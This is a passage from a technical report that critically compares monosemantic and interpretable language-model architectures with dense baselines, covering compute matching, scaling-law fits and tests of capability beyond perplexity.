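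Each baseline was a dense Llama-style model with the same width, depth and training data, about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. The gap in the last column is the difference in loss, calculated as the logarithm of the perplexity ratio.

| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | TopK perplexity | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
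| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The gap grows with depth, which makes sense because a deeper model has more constrained layers. At both widths, the 8-layer dense model reaches a lower loss than the 24-layer TopK model with the same number of tokens, so the compute multiplier of the deepest TopK models is below one half. Extra width can make up for the constraint. The 24-layer TopK model of width 2,048 slightly beats the 24-layer dense model of width 1,024, but each TopK layer has at least twice as many parameters.

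Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless describe the accuracy of the two kinds of model as largely on par, which only some of their scores support. At the largest size, Winogrande accuracy falls only from 53.2% to 52.3%, and OpenBookQA accuracy rises from 25.4% to 27.8%. But accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, falls from 64.1% to 32.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and HellaSwag accuracy falls from 37.5% to 27.9%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rises from 11.7 to 22.0, a much larger increase than on the kind of text the models trained on.

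These accuracy figures need checking. The smallest dense model gets 50% on ARC-Easy with a perplexity of 14.67, while the largest TopK model gets only 33% despite a better perplexity of 11.63. Perplexity is an imperfect guide to accuracy, but such a large gap in this direction is surprising. Some rows in the paper's additional experiments are also unexpectedly identical. One TopK setting has the same six accuracy scores as the dense baseline, which suggests a copying error. The perplexities in the main comparison follow a consistent pattern and are stronger evidence that the constraint hurts performance.

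### What TopK LM's entropy scores measure

The researchers scored units in both models, which few of the other comparisons do. Their metric, token entropy, measures how widely a unit's average activation spreads over the vocabulary. It was about 6 to 7 in the TopK layers and mostly 8 to 9.5 in the dense models. If the logarithm is natural, a unit that responds equally to about 670 tokens has an entropy of 6.5, and one that responds equally to about 12,000 has an entropy of 9.4.

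Lower entropy means that a unit is more selective, not that it has fewer meanings. A unit that responds equally to "cat" and to an opening bracket is polysemantic, but its entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69. A unit that responds equally to 1,000 French words has one meaning, but it gets a worse score because its entropy is 6.9. The TopK constraint also lowers this kind of score directly by keeping each unit silent on most tokens, so an untrained TopK model would be a useful null control.

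Takahashi and colleagues also tested whether the tokens that activate a unit are related. For each unit, they selected the tokens with high average activations, calculated the similarity of every pair, and measured the entropy of these similarities. This semantic entropy was 3.0 to 3.7 in the TopK layers and 4.3 to 4.4 in the dense models. The score depends on how varied the similarities are, not on how high they are. If all the tokens are about equally unrelated, the entropy is low because their similarities fall into a narrow range.

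The researchers then amplified single units while the model wrote a story. Amplifying a unit labeled "work" made the model write about power plants and challenging projects, and amplifying one labeled "number" made it output strings of number words. So these units affect the output in the expected way. The experiment can't rule out that they also have other meanings, and the researchers had selected them for their low semantic entropy.

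The units are also unlikely to all be monosemantic. A layer has at most 2,048 of them, so if each represented only one feature, the layer would probably have to leave out most features of language.

### Monet and MoE-X

Several candidates use Elhage and colleagues' idea of storing many neurons and running only a few per token. They are mixture-of-experts models with smaller and more numerous experts than usual.

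Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in December 2024, has up to 262,144 experts per layer, described in its full name as "monosemantic experts". These experts share most of their parameters because the model assembles each one from two halves and stores 512 versions of each half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations. Each stored half belongs to 512 experts, so even if every expert had one meaning, each half would contribute to many meanings.

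Park and colleagues compared Monet with dense models of similar total size and reported competitive benchmark scores. To support the claim that each expert has one meaning, they showed text that activates particular experts and removed groups of experts associated with a subject or a language. Performance fell mainly in the targeted area. This is evidence that the model keeps different kinds of knowledge apart, but it doesn't show that a typical expert has only one meaning. That would require scoring random samples of both the experts and the dense model's neurons.

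MoE-X, published by Yang and colleagues in 2025, has fewer and larger experts, and its units are the neurons inside them. The experts use ReLU, which keeps many neurons at zero, and the router tends to select experts that would have few active neurons. Yang and colleagues scored these neurons by testing whether they tracked known properties of the board in a model trained on chess games, and by using automated explanations in a language model. They reported better interpretability than with sparse autoencoders and lower perplexity than GPT-2. However, a mixture of experts stores more parameters than a dense model that uses the same compute per token, so the lower perplexity may come from the extra capacity. GPT-2 was also an old baseline by 2025.

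### Experts with a single linear neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank each expert to one neuron and removed its activation function. The layer scores all its neurons for the current token, selects eight, and adds up their outputs:

output(z) = Σ gᵢ · w_outᵢ · (w_inᵢ · z), summed over the selected neurons

The vector z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the selection score of neuron i, and the two weight vectors determine what the neuron reads and writes. The full layer repeats this in several parallel groups. Once the layer has selected its neurons and set their scores, the rest of its computation is linear, which makes it easier to analyze.

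Selecting neurons takes little compute because the layer calculates two short lists of scores instead of scoring each neuron separately. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, so a million neurons need two lists of 1,000. The compute needed for selection therefore grows only with the square root of the number of neurons, which is close to the favorable case that Elhage and colleagues had in mind. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of these layers' parameters are active on any token.

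Schug's is the most direct compute-matched comparison among the candidates. He chose four training budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. For each budget and layer type, he trained models of several sizes and adjusted the number of tokens to keep total compute the same. The baselines were a standard MLP, SwiGLU (a gated MLP common in current models), a conventional mixture of experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts.

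Schug reports that replacing standard feedforward layers with the new ones improved perplexity across the budgets. If that is right, the compute multiplier against a dense model is above 1, better than parity. Restoring an activation function made the model worse, raising perplexity at the largest budget from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

Much of the advantage over dense models probably comes from having more parameters for the same compute, which helps mixtures of experts in general. The differences from PEER, a closer relative, look smaller. Putting PEER's selection method into the new layer raised perplexity from 18.2 to 18.3. Schug points out that equal operations don't mean equal training time, because current chips are much better at dense computation. The largest compute budget was small, about one thirteen-thousandth of what Guide Labs used to train Steerling-8B.

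Schug's interpretability study examined the sets of neurons that the layer selects together, and didn't score whether individual neurons have one meaning. It used a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories for small children. Related words often had similar sets. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the sets for characters' names resembled those for pronouns. For other words, such as "wore", the closest matches had no apparent relation to the word. Replacing the selection scores for one noun with those for another had a moderate effect on which adjective the model predicted next.

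All of this could be true of a model with polysemantic neurons. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from a thousand, so a set can be specific to animals even if each neuron in it also appears in sets for unrelated topics. A dense model's activation patterns might also form similar clusters, but the study has no dense model for comparison. As a reason for optimism, Schug cites work by Herbst and colleagues in which neurons inside experts became less polysemantic as the mixture grew sparser. Schug's results are evidence that sparse layers can be efficient, but they don't show whether the neurons in those layers are monosemantic.

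### Steerling-8B and its layer of concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, describes Steerling-8B. This model has 8 billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Guide Labs constrains only the end of the network. The neurons and attention heads are those of an ordinary transformer, and a concept layer sits between this backbone and the output head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token.

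The layer has more than 33,000 known concepts, each with a name, and about three times as many unknown ones that the model discovers during training. Guide Labs built a system to label the training text with the known concepts. Each concept has its own vector. The layer estimates which concepts are present and divides the backbone's final vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

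The known concepts contribute k̂, the unknown concepts contribute û, and ε is whatever remains of h. The output head receives their sum, h̄, which equals h because of how ε is defined, so the concept layer passes on the same vector it received. During training, Guide Labs sometimes drops ε or substitutes the correct labels, which pushes the model to put information into the concepts. When the finished model generates text using all three parts, its output is the same as the backbone and output head would produce without the concept layer.

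This helps explain how the model keeps its capability. Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder, ε, so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but capability dropped enough that the company kept ε. That drop is a closer measure of the capability lost to a strict concept layer than anything in the comparison of the final models. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier post by the company's founders and a colleague, had described a layer without ε, in which every prediction must go through concepts.

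Because the output head is linear, any token's score divides exactly among the concepts and the remainder. This would be true for any choice of vectors, so it can't show that the concepts' names are right. On the company's own measure, known and unknown concepts together account for 88% of the size of these contributions. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name, and gave an average of 3.8 out of 5. Both scores cover only the concept layer, and nobody applied a comparable test to the neurons and attention heads that compute h.

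The layer still has superposition in this report's terms, although Guide Labs argues that it avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. The layer has about 135,000 concepts, far more than the number of dimensions in h, so their directions have to overlap. To save parameters, Guide Labs also restricted the unknown concepts, about 100,000 in total, to a space of 256 dimensions. The design adds names for many of the directions.

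### How Guide Labs measured the cost

The smaller models give the best evidence on whether a concept layer lowers performance. Ismail and colleagues trained three sizes in each of two families, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. Each model had a counterpart with the same backbone and training data but no concept layer. Within each pair, average scores on five benchmarks nearly overlapped throughout training. The concept layer adds parameters and compute, so the pairs were not matched on either.

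Guide Labs later fitted curves relating loss to compute and concluded that the concept layer adds a small penalty that stays constant with scale. The data for this are thin, because the models with and without the layer had only two compute budgets in common, and in the smallest models the layer held up to 89% of the parameters. The fitted curves also imply that models with the layer would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it, which is hard to believe and probably reflects the distortion at small sizes.

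The curves also predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the model reached 2.72. Guide Labs presents this error of 0.11 nats as a success. It may be one for predicting a large training run, but the prediction is too imprecise to detect a modest penalty. SoLU's penalty before the extra LayerNorm was about as large as this error, although the two losses aren't directly comparable.

Steerling-8B itself has no matched dense counterpart. Guide Labs compared it with six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the others ranged from 48.2% for Llama 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. The company says Steerling scored within about 10% of its peers on average and concludes that interpretability did not reduce capability.

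The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the models differ in training data, architecture and compute. Steerling's lead over the two weakest models comes from a single test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it scored 44%, against 13% for Llama 2 and 17% for DeepSeek 7B. Without GSM8K, its average is 52.9%, and theirs are 54.0% and 54.6%. Steerling's own GSM8K score rose from 14% to 44% during a final stage of training that included much more mathematics, so the lead reflects a choice of data. Testing the concept layer would require training a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and backbone but no concept layer.

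### Baselines and controls

| Candidate | What the builders constrained | Baseline | Held equal | Left unequal | Test of one meaning per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Weights, and activations mildly | Dense model | Pretraining loss | Compute, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 | A few nodes checked by hand; the main score is circuit size |
| Drori's sparse model | Weights | Dense model | Architecture and type of text | Number of nonzero weights | MLP weights in both models, though a description may combine several meanings |
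| TopK LM | Hidden states in all but the last two layers | Dense model | Width, depth and training data | Loss | Entropy scores in both models, which measure selectivity |
| Monet | MLPs, replaced by up to 262,144 experts per layer | Dense models | Approximate total size | Architecture of the MLPs | Examples and removal of groups of experts |
| MoE-X | Activations inside experts, and routing | Dense models, including GPT-2 | Varies by comparison | Stored parameters | Chess properties and automated explanations |
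| Sparsely gated linear neurons | MLPs, replaced by single-neuron experts | MLP, SwiGLU, mixture of experts, PEER | Training compute | Stored parameters and running time | None for neurons; sets of neurons studied in a separate small model |
| Guide Labs' smaller models | Final vector before the output head | Same backbone without the concept layer | Backbone and training data | Parameters and compute | Concept layer only |
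| Steerling-8B | Final vector before the output head | Six open models | Approximate size | Data, compute and architecture | Concept layer only |

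## Matching the dense baseline on compute, data, parameters and tuning

No dense baseline can match a candidate in every respect. A model that stores a million neurons but runs only eight of them per token has many parameters for the compute it uses. Whoever runs the comparison therefore has to decide whether to match parameters or compute, and that decision can change which model wins.

### What "equal size" can mean

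| Measure to match | What it counts | Models it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Every number the model stores | Models that use all their parameters on every token |
| Active parameters | The parameters that one token uses | Models with a large store of mostly idle units |
| Training operations | Multiplications and additions over the whole training run | Models that need little work per token and can therefore train on more text |
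| Inference operations | Multiplications and additions per generated token | Models that spend heavily on training or storage instead |
| Memory | Weights, plus the data that attention keeps about earlier tokens | Models that reuse their weights |
| Wall-clock time | Seconds on particular hardware | Models whose operations suit the hardware, usually dense ones |

For ordinary dense models, these measures mostly rise and fall together. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. Training on that token takes about 6N, because working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N operations.

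A sparse model's parameter count can mean the number of nonzero weights or the number of positions in its weight matrices. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, these differ by a factor of about 1,000, and a dense baseline could match either. The count of nonzero weights also omits the information that the model stores in which weights are nonzero. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, not much less than the 16 bits that many models use for a weight's value.

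### A mixture of experts that both wins and loses

In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) compared one mixture-of-experts model with two dense models on TinyStories. The mixture has four experts per layer and runs two of them on each token. One dense model matches the mixture's active parameter count, and the other matches its total parameter count. All three used the same tokenizer, data, optimizer and number of layers. The losses below are averages over three training runs.

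| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Active parameters (millions) | Active parameters outside the embeddings (millions) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active parameters | 14.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.655 |
| Mixture of experts | 21.1 | 14.8 | 7.1 | 1.579 |
| Dense, equal total parameters | 21.1 | 21.1 | 9.5 | 1.561 |

The mixture beats the first dense model by 0.076 nats and loses to the second by 0.018. Both comparisons are valid, but they test different things. The second dense model uses 43% more parameters on each token than the mixture. Interpolating between the two dense models shows that the mixture matches a dense model of about 19.7 million parameters, so its idle experts improve performance, but less than parameters used on every token would.

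The match on active parameters is also looser than the totals suggest. Wael reached the target by widening the dense model, which enlarged its embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector) to 9.6 million of its 14.9 million parameters. The mixture has about a third more active parameters in its attention and MLP layers, which may explain some of its advantage. This problem mostly affects tiny models, because embeddings are a much smaller share of a large model's parameters.

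Between 40 million and 426 million training tokens, the mixture's lead over the first dense model grew and its deficit against the second shrank, though it never caught up with the second. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed mixture can outperform a dense model with the same total parameters and training compute. A mixture uses less compute per token, so it needs more tokens to use the same total compute. Wael held the number of tokens equal instead, so the two findings are compatible.

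Candidates such as Monet and Schug's linear neurons, which have far more parameters than they use at once, need to be compared with both dense baselines and with an ordinary mixture of experts that has the same total and active parameter counts. Without the mixture of experts, gains from the extra parameters can offset losses from keeping units monosemantic, and the comparison with dense models will show only the net effect.

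### Two dense baselines for a looped model

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped model with two dense baselines at a larger scale. The looped model isn't presented as monosemantic, but matching it to a dense baseline poses the same problem in reverse. It sends each token through the same 24 layers up to four times, so it uses more compute than its stored parameter count suggests. One baseline has the same 24 layers but uses them once. The other has 72 separate layers, so it performs as many operations at inference as three passes through the loop. All three models trained on the same 310 billion tokens.

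| | Looped, three passes | Dense, 1.4 billion parameters | Dense, 3.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters (billions) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Inference operations per token (billions) | 7.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Training operations per token (billions) | 32.0 | 8.0 | 22.8 |
| Memory for one text of 4,096 tokens (GiB) | 4.9 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Memory for 32 such texts (GiB) | 74.7 | 26.7 | 79.3 |
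| Tokens generated per second, one text at a time | 173 | 499 | 174 |
| GSM8K | 81.6% | 69.1% | 82.8% |
| MMLU | 55.9% | 46.5% | 58.2% |
| HellaSwag | 58.9% | 57.3% | 67.9% |

With three or four passes, the looped model beats a dense model of equal size on all 12 benchmarks. The three-pass model only ties or trails a dense model that uses the same number of inference operations, with the largest gaps on knowledge and common sense. Both baselines are needed to show that looping gets better results from 1.4 billion parameters but, at three passes, does not improve on a dense model with equal inference compute.

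Neither dense baseline matches the looped model's training compute. Training the looped model with all four passes took four times as many operations as training the small dense model and 1.4 times as many as training the large one. With the same compute as the looped model, the small dense model could have trained on about four times as many tokens. Marchenko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this comparison.

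The looped model needs about half as much memory as the large dense one when processing a single text, but only 6% less when processing 32 at once. With 32 texts, the attention data takes up more memory than the parameters, and both models store the same amount of it.

### The equal-compute design

The usual way to compare architectures on training compute is an isoFLOP experiment, which trains each with the same number of floating-point operations. For a monosemantic candidate, it would go as follows.

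1. Fix the training text, its order, the tokenizer and the test text for both kinds of model.
2. Choose at least four compute budgets, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
3. At each budget, train several sizes of each kind of model. Larger models get fewer tokens, so that every run costs the same. For a dense model with N parameters and a budget of C operations, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N).
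4. Give both kinds of model the same number of trial runs to find a good learning rate, batch size and other settings.
5. Take the lowest loss that each kind reaches at each budget.
6. Repeat those best runs with different random seeds.
7. Work out how much compute the dense model needs to reach the candidate's loss.

Using the same tokenizer for both models matters because loss is averaged per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict. The formula in step 3 leaves out some operations, such as attention's comparisons between tokens and the selection of experts. These omissions cancel out when both models have similar layers. For an unusual candidate, counting every operation directly is safer.

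Step 3 includes several sizes because different architectures do best at different sizes. Schug also tested several sizes and found that mixtures of experts tended to do best with larger models than dense layers did at the same budget. Fixing one size for all of them would have favored whichever layer it suited. His budgets of 1, 6, 10 and 60 times 10¹⁷ operations are less conveniently spaced, because the middle two are close together and the whole range covers a factor of 60.

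Researchers often estimate the best model size for each compute budget by fitting a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives biased estimates even on noise-free data, because the true curve is not a parabola. The bias grows when the tested sizes cover a wider range and when model size and training data affect the loss at different rates. With constants typical of text models, the estimate shifts by 0.3% when the tested sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and by 4.1% when they range from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

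Errors can be larger in real experiments. On published runs for Meta's Llama 3, the parabola method gave a training token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole loss surface did. By the direct fit's estimate, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute. The errors for a candidate and a dense model may not cancel if their curves have different shapes, and an error of several percent could decide a close comparison. Czech and colleagues recommend the direct fit and describe a way to make it numerically stable.

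### Equal tuning and repeated runs

Tuning both models equally can require giving them different settings. Gao and colleagues found that models with fewer nonzero weights need higher learning rates, and scaled the rate in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Keeping one weight in 1,000 thus multiplies the rate by about 32. A sparse model would train badly at the dense model's learning rate, and the poor result would look like an effect of sparsity. Gao and colleagues avoided this by testing a range of learning rates in every experiment.

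*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) treats each combination of model size and token count as a separate search over learning rate and batch size, since a scaling law needs the best achievable loss at each one. Four compute budgets with five model sizes each make 20 combinations per architecture, and trying nine settings for each combination takes 180 runs. The paper tries to reduce the number of runs by predicting losses from earlier ones.

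Even with an equal number of tuning trials, the dense model has an advantage because researchers have been improving its settings for years. Tuning can also favor the new architecture, because its builders usually know it better than they know the baseline. Wael, for example, tried several routing schemes before choosing one for the mixture, then trained all three models at the same peak learning rate, so the mixture may have had more tuning than the dense models. One remedy is to have the baseline tuned by someone who wants the dense model to win.

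Learning-rate schedules can also affect small budgets more than large ones. Schug raised the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps, with 262,144 tokens in each step. At the smallest budget, a dense model with 20 training tokens per parameter would train for about 2,200 steps, so almost half its training would be warm-up. At the largest budget, warm-up would be 6% of training. If the warm-up was the same at every budget and harms some layers less than others, part of any trend across the budgets could come from the schedule.

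Random seeds set a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training text. In Wael's experiment, the standard deviation of the loss across three seeds was 0.001 to 0.003 nats. The mixture's loss was higher than the larger dense model's by 0.016, 0.020 and 0.018 nats in the three runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.013 to 0.023. That is precise enough to show that the larger dense model is better in this setting.

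Many differences between architectures are smaller. The rise in perplexity that Schug saw with PEER's selection method amounts to only 0.006 nats. If Schug's runs vary about as much as Wael's, confirming it would take several repeats. Marchenko and colleagues trained each configuration once, and their error margins cover only the choice of test questions. Repeats may be too expensive at large scale, but small runs can at least be repeated to estimate the noise.

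### Converting a loss gap into compute

A difference of 0.05 nats means little by itself. To see what it costs, we need to know how fast a dense model's loss falls as compute grows. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 dense models at DeepMind in 2022, including one called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of text.

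Researchers find the five constants by comparing the formula's predictions with the measured losses on a logarithmic scale and limiting the influence of outliers. A search that starts from one guess can get stuck on a poor answer. The standard procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), runs a search from every point on a grid (4,500 points in the original version) and keeps the best result.

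The original constants were nevertheless wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published figure by converting the colors of its dots back into losses. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. Their corrected fit is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take a dense model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. The formula gives 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 nats. Suppose a candidate with the same training compute reaches 2.580, a gap of 0.05. A smaller dense model would also reach 2.580 if its parameters and tokens were both multiplied by some factor s for which

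0.357/s^0.3478 + 0.356/s^0.3658 = 2.580 − 1.817 = 0.763

The solution is s ≈ 0.827, which gives a dense model with about 830 million parameters trained on 16.5 billion tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the dense model needs 0.827² ≈ 0.68 times as much compute as the candidate, or about a third less. This ratio is the candidate's compute multiplier.

There is a shortcut when the dense model has the best size for each budget. The part of its loss above E then falls in proportion to C^−0.178, and inverting this gives

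multiplier ≈ ((L_dense − E) / (L_candidate − E))^5.6

Here (0.713/0.763)^5.6 is again 0.68. Because the exponent is large, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Czech and colleagues use the same inversion to calculate how much compute a badly chosen model size wastes. Elhage and colleagues similarly expressed SoLU's loss as an equivalent dense model size, with the number of tokens fixed.

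The multiplier of roughly 0.7 is fairly robust. It is 0.70 if the dense model keeps its billion parameters and trains on fewer tokens, and 0.69 if we use the original constants to four decimal places.

The formula is much less reliable as a substitute for a real baseline. Hoffmann's team published the formula's constants rounded to two decimal places, and the rounded constants predict a loss of 2.580 nats for this dense model instead of 2.530. That error is as large as the gap in the example, so anyone who compared the candidate's measured loss with the rounded prediction would have wrongly concluded that the candidate matched the dense model.

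The constants are also specific to one body of text and one tokenizer, so the worked example only gives a sense of scale. Wael's models, with about 20 million parameters, reach losses below 1.6 on TinyStories, which is under the formula's lower limit of 1.817. A fair test needs a new curve fitted to dense models trained on the same text as the candidate.

The baseline's size also affects the comparison. By the formula, a dense model with 4 billion parameters trained on 5 billion tokens uses the same compute as the one in the example, but its predicted loss is 0.10 nats higher. With 250 million parameters and 80 billion tokens, it is 0.08 nats higher. Against either baseline, a candidate with a multiplier of about one half would appear to match dense models.

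### Why the trend across budgets matters

The same gap in loss is harder to close as models get larger, because a large dense model has less loss left to remove. The table applies the corrected constants to dense models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. It compares two hypothetical candidates that look identical at 1 billion parameters. The first has a multiplier of 0.68 at every size, and the second trails the dense model by 0.05 nats at every size.

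| Dense parameters | Training operations | Dense loss | Gap of the first candidate (nats) | Multiplier of the second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.44 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 320 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.89 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| 3.2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.29 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The first candidate wastes the same share of its compute at every scale, but its gap shrinks to almost nothing, which could look like evidence that monosemanticity stops hurting performance in large models. The second has a constant gap and becomes steadily less competitive as scale increases. If the constant penalty that Guide Labs inferred for its concept layer is constant in nats, the layer behaves like the second candidate.

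A single budget isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Two budgets give a slope, but any two points lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether the slope is real. A third provides one check, and a fourth begins to show how much the points scatter. The budgets also need to be far apart. The second candidate's multiplier falls by only 0.07 between the first two rows, a tenfold increase in compute, and poor tuning at one budget could hide a change that small.

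The trend is especially important here because of the superposition argument. If larger dense models gain more from packing in rare features, a monosemantic model could match them while both are small but fall behind at larger scales. A multiplier of 0.5 that holds steady or rises over a thousandfold increase in compute would be more promising for monosemantic models than a multiplier of 1 that is falling.

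Extending the trend beyond the tested budgets is risky. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. Where the tests went far outside the fitted range, the formula's errors were three to seven times as large as inside it. At 70 billion parameters, the original constants already give the second candidate a multiplier of 0.27, while the corrected constants give 0.21.

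### Separating slow software from the cost of monosemanticity

The number of operations predicts running time well when both models use dense matrices. The large dense model of Marchenko and colleagues needs 2.85 times as many operations per token as the small one and takes 2.87 times as long to generate text. Their looped model uses as many operations as the large one and runs at the same speed.

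On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, according to figures that Gao and colleagues cite. Sparse models with scattered nonzero weights have to use the rest of the chip, which performs about 60 trillion. Skipping the zeros should therefore be faster than dense multiplication once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%, because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

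This makes the 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty of weight-sparse models hard to interpret. In the sparsest of them, counting only multiplications by nonzero weights would reduce the work in the weight matrices about a thousandfold, which could in principle cancel the whole penalty when the model runs. Training is harder to speed up. About a third of its operations calculate how each weight should change, and in the method of Gao and colleagues that step includes the zero weights too, because any of them might become nonzero. Even if the other two-thirds took no time, training would be only three times faster. The models also become sparse gradually, over the first half of training or longer.

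Better engineering should reduce some of this overhead. For example, Gao and colleagues sped up the step that selects the largest values by replacing the standard sorting routine. They argue that other overhead probably won't go away, because any chip needs extra wiring to send individual weights to arbitrary places. Chips do support a regular pattern in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

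A fair report would give two compute multipliers, one based on the operations that the model's design strictly requires and one based on measured time on named hardware. If the first is near 1 and the second is far lower, the shortfall comes from hardware and software. It still raises the cost of deploying the model, but it isn't evidence about whether single-meaning units limit what a model can learn.

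A low multiplier in required operations could still be due to sparsity rather than monosemanticity. To find out, researchers can vary how monosemantic the units are while keeping the architecture and its sparsity fixed, as Jermyn and colleagues did in their toy networks. In a language model, the same experiment would compare versions that run at the same speed, so hardware could not explain any difference in loss between them.

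## Testing capability beyond perplexity

A compute multiplier is calculated from the average loss over all tokens, and common tokens dominate that average. Suppose the tokens that complete rare facts make up one token in a thousand. If a dense model gives them a probability of 80% and the candidate gives them 4%, the candidate's loss on those tokens is 3 nats higher, but its average loss rises by only 0.003 nats. Two training runs of the same model differed by about that much in Wael's experiment, so the candidate would seem to match the dense model despite missing nearly all of these facts.

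Something similar happened when Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B. Validation loss stayed flat in the second half of the run, but accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak, ending at 29.8%. Guessing would give 25%. The company traced the drop to a training schedule that hid too much of each text from the model.

### When equal loss means equal ability

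Some evidence suggests that comparing perplexity is enough. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho et al., 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and perplexity have the same capabilities, even when their architectures differ. If this held for monosemantic models, further tests would be unnecessary.

Other experiments with fixed data don't fit this rule. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow layers. The wide model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares ways of restricting a model's weight matrices during training. At 130 million and 350 million parameters, the method with the lowest perplexity was not the best on several groups of tasks.

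The most relevant exception comes from *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, all trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts lowered the training loss and improved scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems improved only up to a point and then fell. Among models with equal loss, those that ran more experts per token were better at mathematics. The same pattern held for writing code.

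Monet and Schug's layers also store many units and run only a few of them per token. Such a model might retain trivia but lose some reasoning ability because it does too little computation per token, regardless of what its units represent. An ordinary mixture of experts with the same total and active parameters should then show the same weakness, so including one in the comparison would help identify the cause.

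### What a monosemantic model should lose first

The superposition hypothesis predicts the reverse, that knowledge suffers before reasoning. In the smallest toy case, storing two features in one dimension instead of dropping one reduces the error 5-fold for features present 10% of the time and 5,000-fold for features present 0.01% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions. But in absolute terms, rare features add almost nothing to the loss, so losing them barely changes the average.

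If a monosemantic model has fewer units than there are useful features, training should keep the features that lower the loss most. How much a feature lowers the loss is roughly how often it occurs multiplied by how much it helps each time. Facts about obscure people and places lower it little, because each one is rare and knowing one doesn't help much with the others. Features of minor languages could also be lost. If a language makes up 0.1% of the training text, a grammatical feature found in one of every hundred words of that language occurs in about one of every 100,000 words overall.

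It is harder to predict how well a monosemantic model will handle unusual combinations of concepts. Two unrelated features that each occur on one token in a thousand occur together on one in a million, so a unit reserved for the pair would be almost useless. But the model may not need one, since it can activate the two features' units together. It might do better than a dense model here, because a dense model's overlapping directions interfere most when several features are active at once. The monosemantic model should mainly fail on combinations whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts, such as rare idioms.

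### Rare tasks and model size

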